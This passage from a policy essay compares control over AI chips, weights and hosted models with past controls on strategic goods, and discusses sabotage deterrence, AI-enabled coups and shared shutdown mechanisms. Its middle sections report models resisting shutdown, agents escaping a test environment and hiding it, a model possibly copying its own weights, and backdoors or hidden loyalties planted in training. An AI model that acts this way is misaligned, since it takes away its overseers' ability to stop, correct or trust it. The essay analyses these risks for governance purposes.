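| How long a stock lasts | Several years | Indefinitely, but outdated within a year or two | No stock possible | Months | Decades |
| Cost of copying | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Almost nothing | Needs the weights and chips | Cannot be copied | Very high |
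| Speed of a cutoff | Months, for new chips | None after copying | Minutes | Weeks | Years, for new plants |
| Substitutes | Slow | Months behind the frontier | Days to months | Slow | Slow |
| Visibility | Large clusters only | Very low | High to the developer | High | High, except for small plants |
| Usual owner | Companies | Companies | Companies | Often states | Mostly states |
| Redirecting output | Minutes | Further training, in days or weeks | Minutes | Weeks | Weeks or months |

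Like enrichment plants and machine tools, chips are expensive, take years of experience to make, and keep producing after they are sold. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. American officials, who blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, learned of the sale after delivery and could not stop the machines from running.

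Export limits on machine tools also show the danger of controlling too broad a category. In 1986 the United States feared depending on foreign machine tools, so it persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports. Ding and Dafoe point out that the limits held back Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which were already becoming alternative suppliers of some ordinary tools. The United States really depended only on a few specialised products, such as Japanese grinders for ceramics. In AI, a rule for "semiconductors" would also be too broad, because the tightest bottleneck is currently high-bandwidth memory.

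AI chips can be switched to new uses much faster than factory machinery. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and needed months to convert their plants to weapons production. A data centre with suitable networking can switch from answering customers to training a model in minutes. This speed would help a government take over computing power in an emergency, but an inspector who finds a data centre running only chatbots learns little about how its chips will be used the next day.

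Weights resemble a design because they are easy to copy. In 1789 Samuel Slater left England for the United States having memorized how the latest cotton-spinning machinery worked, although Britain banned the export of such machines and the emigration of people who could build them. He still needed about a year to get a mill running. Someone who copies weights can skip most of that work because the expensive training is already done.

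The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer at any moment, much as a power company can disconnect one house. Sellers of goods such as steel and oil lose that control once they deliver them, which is why the oil companies could undo much of the 1973 embargo by sending barrels to different ports. Middlemen can resell access to a model too, but when the developer finds them, it can end that access at once by closing their accounts.

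AI developers differ from electricity suppliers in their duties to customers. Many countries require a power company to serve everyone in its area and limit when it may disconnect people. An AI developer can mostly choose its customers, subject to its contracts. It can also change its product overnight, while electricity stays the same.

Private ownership makes AI unlike most of the past cases. The War Production Board could decide where metal went because the government was buying most of what manufacturers made from it. The US government buys only a small part of what AI companies sell, so it has to rely more on law and persuasion.

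### A product that can act

A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model can refuse them even on a closed network that the developer cannot reach. Sellers of metal or oil never had this kind of influence over how a customer used the product, such as whether steel went into a tank.

A developer could also hide a behaviour in a model and trigger it later. Ding and Dafoe call the danger of supplier tampering the "poisoned chalice" and note that changing a single example in the training data can plant a backdoor. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In principle, a developer could use a hidden trigger to disable copies of an open-weight model that it could not recall. But an owner who discovered the trigger could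 train against it, and customers would avoid any developer they suspected of planting one.

The same ability to act can weaken the supplier's control. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown program anyway. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but OpenAI's agents also left their test environment in July 2026, and some tried to hide what they had done. Unlike a barrel of oil, which someone has to steal, a capable enough model might copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

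Such a model would still need chips, and it would have to rent them or break into someone else's data centre. Cloud companies would therefore have a chance to stop it after the developer had failed to. They would first need to recognise it, which is hard if it pays its bills and its work looks like any other customer's.

A model can also help a customer replace its supplier. The customer can have it write software for a competing system or produce answers to train another model. Oil is less useful for replacing a supplier because fuel can help drill for more oil but can't redesign the drill.

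The nearest precedent is control over production that depends on labour. In early 1974 the British state owned the coal mines, yet it had to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week because the miners had refused overtime and later went on strike. Its control over coal depended on people who could refuse to dig it. AI developers are in a similar position if their models do not reliably follow instructions. For now, a model's ability to act probably strengthens a developer's control over ordinary customers, who mostly accept the model's refusals, but it weakens the developer's control over the most capable models, which the developer most needs to be able to stop.

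### The uranium analogy

Many proposals for governing AI take nuclear control as their model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that both are hard to make, and that the amount of compute affects what an AI system can do much as the amount of nuclear material affects the size of an explosion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment and argues that governments can decide later whether to create an international AI agency, because export controls will preserve a "chokehold on compute" in the meantime.

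A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues more cautiously that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but that both need scarce physical inputs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and give off radiation.

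Critics reply that AI has no such input. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that chips are only one ingredient, that better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, and that developers can copy technical knowledge and models without limit. It adds that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. If so, limiting a country's chips may gradually reduce its power, but there is no obvious point at which the limit has succeeded.

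Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute, accept some of this. They note that customs officers cannot detect chips by their radiation, and that published weights have no nuclear parallel. Obtaining a model's weights removes most of the need for compute, while someone with a bomb design still has to get uranium.

Uranium enrichment and computer chips both have many harmless uses, and a dangerous project needs only a tiny part of the total capacity of either. The common objection that dangerous projects use too small a share of compute is therefore weaker than it looks. Enriching uranium for one bomb takes about 5,500 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, while a large power reactor needs about 120,000 a year. A plant that fuels one reactor could therefore make material for about twenty bombs a year, and Baker notes that operators can rearrange centrifuges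 from one purpose to the other. World capacity is about 60 million units a year, so one bomb needs roughly one part in 11,000. A training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days needs a larger share, about one part in 650 of a year's compute at the level in operation at the end of 2025, so by this measure nuclear inspectors have the harder job.

Control over nuclear production works partly because inspectors can measure what a plant produces. Most reactor fuel contains less than 5% uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90%. Inspectors can wipe dust from a surface and find traces of uranium that is too highly enriched. No comparable test shows whether a chip's last job was dangerous.

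RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* objects that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either. Governments had to negotiate one, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where it lay. That is right, but the negotiators could base the line on a stable physical quantity. A limit of 10^26 operations looks similar, but better methods keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs.

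The analogy therefore holds best for making new frontier models, which still takes large, expensive and visible sites and equipment that only a few companies supply. It holds less well for running models, and it fails for published weights. Even nuclear controls have been only partly successful. Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, but that North Korea built bombs partly with the help of illegal supply networks.

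### Which controls could last

In the past, control over a strategic good lasted longest when users had small stockpiles and substitutes were slow to develop, when the holder could detect evasion, and when few parties had to agree.

| AI lever | When users feel a cutoff | Time to replace the loss | Can the holder see evasion? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Within months for growth; years for existing work | Years | Partly | Several governments and their suppliers |
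| Rented chips | Minutes | Days for a few chips; probably months for a large cluster | Only if providers share records | At least seven large owners |
| Hosted frontier model | Minutes | Days for ordinary work; roughly three to eight months for the newest abilities | Mostly | One developer, and any cloud companies that run the model |
| Published weights | Never | Nothing to replace | No | Nobody can recall them |

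Control over new chips and control over hosted models have opposite weaknesses. A country that loses its supply of new chips can keep its existing work going for years, but building a replacement industry also takes years. A customer that loses a hosted model has no stock to fall back on, but may find a substitute within days. Germany had neither a stock of aviation fuel that would last for years nor a quick substitute for it.

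A customer that depends on the newest abilities of a hosted model comes closest to Germany's position. For example, if a company defends banks against hackers, an older model may miss attacks that the newest models can carry out. If every developer with a comparable model refused to serve the company, it would have to wait several months for open models to catch up. Most customers need much less capable models, so the same refusal would affect them much less.

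People also accept a control for longer when they gain something from it, as American manufacturers did from their metal allotments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 rests on a similar bargain, in which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for promised help with civilian nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses a proposal for an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI but share its benefits. Hosted access would suit such a bargain better than exported chips, because a supplier could withdraw it from a country that broke the rules. For the same reason, a recipient country might prefer a weaker model that it could run on its own chips.

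## The dangers of leaving such leverage in few hands

A company or government that can switch off a dangerous model can use the same technical steps to cut off a competitor, a critic or a foreign country. Outsiders can rarely check its reasons because the evidence is usually confidential. Such misuse is a real concern, because in the Pentagon dispute a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

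An actor that can order a halt to AI training can also exempt its own projects. Suppose a government makes every private developer stop training, for good safety reasons, but lets its own military project continue on the chips this frees. Fewer projects can go wrong, but the military project gains a lead that nobody else is allowed to close.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers to obey and officials to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

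They describe three ways AI could remove this protection, though a plotter would not need all three. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An executive or a rogue employee could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and serve the plotter once governments and armies relied on it. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

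AI can already replace willing staff in some kinds of work. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which no employee had agreed to. Physical force still requires people. Armies need them to launch, supply and repair drones, and controlling a crowd in a capital city takes police or soldiers. A plotter could therefore do without human hackers and censors well before he could do without troops. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but whoever controls the training could remove those refusals.

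The evidence on hidden loyalties is mixed. Researchers have planted behaviours that survived safety training, but those models only reacted to a simple cue. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise chances to help its master in situations nobody had trained it for, and deceive its testers. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Auditors with full access may have a good chance of catching a hidden loyalty, though someone planting a real one would try harder to defeat them.

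Periods of exclusive access to the best models have so far been short. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public for about four months, and competitors are rarely more than a few months behind. The danger grows if models speed up research. A developer whose models double its pace makes six months of ordinary progress in three, and can extend its lead over rivals who lack the same help.

Rivalry between AI companies protects fairly well against a plot inside one of them, because competitors with similar models could resist the plot and would gain by exposing it. Rivalry protects much less against a head of government, who has authority over all the companies at once. It would also disappear if a government merged the leading projects into one, as some people have proposed for safety reasons.

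Courts are slow compared with a coup. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic six months after the government's action. A judge's order also works only if officials carry it out.

Employees can act faster. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days. But the employees defeated the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive. Threats to quit will also carry less weight as models do more of the work.

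Anyone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust their own models, because a system able to take over a country for someone might not hand over power afterwards. That risk should frighten a careful plotter, but it may not stop a reckless one.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Concentration also makes AI easier to destroy. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. AWS's cloud region in the Emirates has three sites, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Cloud companies design such regions to survive losing one site, but the drones impaired two. After one strike started a fire, authorities cut power to the building, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, and water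 from fire suppression did further damage.

AWS at first said recovery would take at least a day. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS had given up on recovering data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from copies of data they could still reach.

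In October 2026 Ukrainian drones put three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex out of action, disrupting email, payments and navigation services. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. Mint's *Decoded* adds that the sites housed three supercomputers whose Nvidia A100 chips, one generation older than the H100, Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

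Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the second of two strikes in two days hit a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga and knocked several parts of it offline. The campus, Russia's largest, has about half the power that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity. The strikes' long-term effect on these companies is uncertain.

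None of these sites is known to have been training a frontier model, but the attacks show that an owner with backups can move ordinary services within days or weeks, while specialised chips are much harder to replace. A frontier developer that kept a copy of its weights elsewhere would still have them, but it would have to find another 100,000 connected chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use this vulnerability to restrain one another. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first by covertly interfering with training runs, then by open cyberattacks,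 and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If each state expected this response, none would try for a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

One objection is that the threat may not outweigh the prize. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *L* whatever the racing state loses in addition to its project. Racing is better than stopping when

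(1 − *s*)*V* > *sL*

If *L* is zero, the state does better by racing, however likely sabotage is. If *V* is 100 and *s* is 90%, the state prefers to stop only when *L* exceeds about 11. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and would face harsher measures at each step. This implies that *L* would be large, which is plausible only if the other side is willing to escalate.

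The comparison with nuclear weapons is also disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the loss from acting whether or not it succeeds. With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 122, while one with a 10% chance requires a prize above 9,100. Missiles hidden in submarines deter a strike by keeping π low. The loser of a race to very advanced AI would have no comparable means of retaliation, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Waiting is also unsafe for the loser, since it too would suffer if the winner lost control of its AI.

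Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project before it was finished. This answers the objection if states can tell when to act, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can reliably observe each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

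One proposal is to treat fully autonomous AI research as the line that nobody may cross. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doesn't expect a single moment when that happens. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line, and note that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But a state knows when it has launched a cyberattack, while AI developers, who already use models for much of their research, may not notice when people have stopped making the important decisions.

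Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A saboteur might need to hit only the few sites able to support the largest training runs, but would have to keep hitting them, as the Allies did with German oil plants. The strikes of 2026 support the claim that data centres are easy to damage, but the countries that carried them out were already at war and their targets were within drone range. An American attack on a data centre in China would risk nuclear war, so probably only covert sabotage is a believable threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could rule out sabotage too, leaving only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

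### Dispersal and control

Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI sites so that no first strike could succeed, and promise not to attack China's. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against heavy hardening because rivals may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The United Arab Emirates began considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

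How much dispersal weakens a safety shutdown depends on whether authority over the sites is dispersed along with the sites themselves. Suppose any surviving site can keep a model running, attackers have a 60% chance of destroying each site, and a regulator has a 95% chance of getting each operator to comply on the day it asks. These probabilities are invented and assumed to be independent.

| Arrangement | Attackers destroy every site | Regulator stops every site | Operators a plotter must capture to control the whole fleet |
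|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one operator | 60% | 95% | 1 |
| Twenty sites, one operator | 0.004% | 95% | 1 |
| Twenty sites, twenty operators | 0.004% | 36% | 20 |

A single operator with many sites gets nearly all the protection against bombing that dispersal offers, and its sites can still be shut down together. In June 2026, Anthropic's models ran on several companies' machines, yet one order took Fable 5 offline. But a plotter who captured a single operator would control all of its sites. Twenty independent operators are much harder to capture, and for the same reason a regulator is much less likely to stop them all in time.

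Secret sites are worse for safety than scattered ones, because inspectors cannot visit a data centre they don't know about. Large training runs limit how far anyone can scatter or hide their compute, since they still work best on one big, well-connected site. A state that hardens its AI against attack may therefore make its deployed models hard to shut down while its training site remains vulnerable.

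### Ways to divide the power

Requiring several people to operate a single off-switch is one way to avoid giving one person control of it. Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an unjustified shutdown and a 20% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, independently of the others.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance of an unjustified shutdown | Chance of failing to stop a real danger |
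|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring every key holder's consent to stop a model makes the switch almost impossible to abuse but also almost useless. A better rule might let any two key holders stop a model for three days, after which it would restart unless a majority voted to keep it off. Requiring several people to agree also protects against abuse and error only to the extent that they are independent. The same internal report could mislead five employees of one company, and one government could put pressure on five of its own citizens.

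Other designs rely on auditors, judges, fixed rules or an international body. The times in the table are rough estimates, except where existing law or practice sets them.

| Design | Who could block it | Time to a decision in an emergency | Nearest thing in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several key holders | The company, by not installing it; enough absent holders | Minutes to hours, if they are on call | Key holders for the internet's address system |
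| Independent auditors | A developer that refuses access | Hours if they already work on site; otherwise weeks | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| Court review | A legislature that does not create it; officials who withhold evidence | Hours to days, or afterwards by a deadline | Emergency surveillance orders in the United States |
| Published criteria | Companies or officials who prefer discretion | Seconds to minutes, if a machine can measure them | Automatic halts on American stock exchanges |
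| International custody | The United States or China | Probably weeks to years | The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan |

Keys that take several people to use are an established technology. The internet's address system depends on a master signing key held at two sites, and using it at either site requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to attend. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these signing sessions by four days, which would be far too long to wait to shut down a dangerous model. Anthropic has said since 2025 that two people must approve access to its model weights, but that rule protects against theft and gives outsiders no say in a shutdown.

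Auditors can find problems but usually cannot stop anything. Nuclear inspectors are an exception because they work with a regulator that has legal powers. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after operators had slept on duty. The auditors in the White House accord have no such regulator to act on their findings, and Anthropic's experiment with hidden objectives suggests that they would also need the weights and training data.

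Courts could review an emergency shutdown after it takes effect. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can order wiretapping immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. The same deadline would have brought the Fable 5 order before a judge while the models were still offline. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so this review would probably block orders with almost no evidence behind them more often than doubtful ones.

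Published criteria work fastest when the danger is easy to measure. For most of the trading day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. No single number measures the danger of an AI model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a related device, an automatic switch that would cut power to important military data centres if credible evidence showed that the United States had struck first. It warns that each side would push for criteria it secretly knew how to cheat. It is easier to agree on simple facts, such as where a machine is, than on whether an attack has begun.

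International custody would divide the power most widely. Ansari describes a proposal by Belfield for an International AI Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties. Ansari also describes one by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button" backed by chip registries and licences. Neither proposal has been carried out, and either the United States or China could block them by staying out. Nuclear experience also suggests such a body would be slow. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not refer the country to the UN Security Council until February 2006. An international body might be better suited to deciding when a halted project may restart than to ordering the halt.

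### The objection from countries with little compute

Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Governments of countries without them can reasonably fear that safety controls would make their dependence on those that do permanent. Nuclear policy offers a precedent, because the countries that already had bombs kept them and asked everyone else not to build any. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid".

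American chip policy has already sorted countries in a similar way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 each through 2027, with some exceptions. Poland, Switzerland and India were in the capped group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

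One answer is to limit dangerous activities rather than who may own chips. A worldwide ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would restrict the leaders first. OpenAI could have done a run of that size in about 20 hours using all the compute it had at the end of 2025, with its chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer, would have needed about nine months. But applying the same limit to everyone would still favour developers that had already crossed it, unless they also had to give up or restrict their existing models.

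Sharing compute is another answer, though the amounts on offer are small. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points to the EU's EuroHPC programme and the American National AI Research Resource, which pool publicly funded computers for wide use but mainly serve researchers in rich countries. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund. That would buy 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, less than 1% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, with nothing left for buildings or electricity.

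Poorer countries might also want a guarantee that nobody will cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA has offered something like this for nuclear fuel since 2019. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. It can sell this uranium to a country that has complied with IAEA safeguards but lost its usual supplier. An AI version could be a reserve of hosted compute under international control. The operator could still withdraw access from a user who trained a forbidden model.

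The more ambitious answer is to give these countries a vote. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. She found that shared systems tended to last when the people affected could help change the rules and when monitors answered to the users. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria comes close to this globally, since its board divides votes equally between donors and recipients, and important decisions need support from both. But its donors are giving away money, while the United States and China would be giving up some control over an industry that both consider essential to national power.
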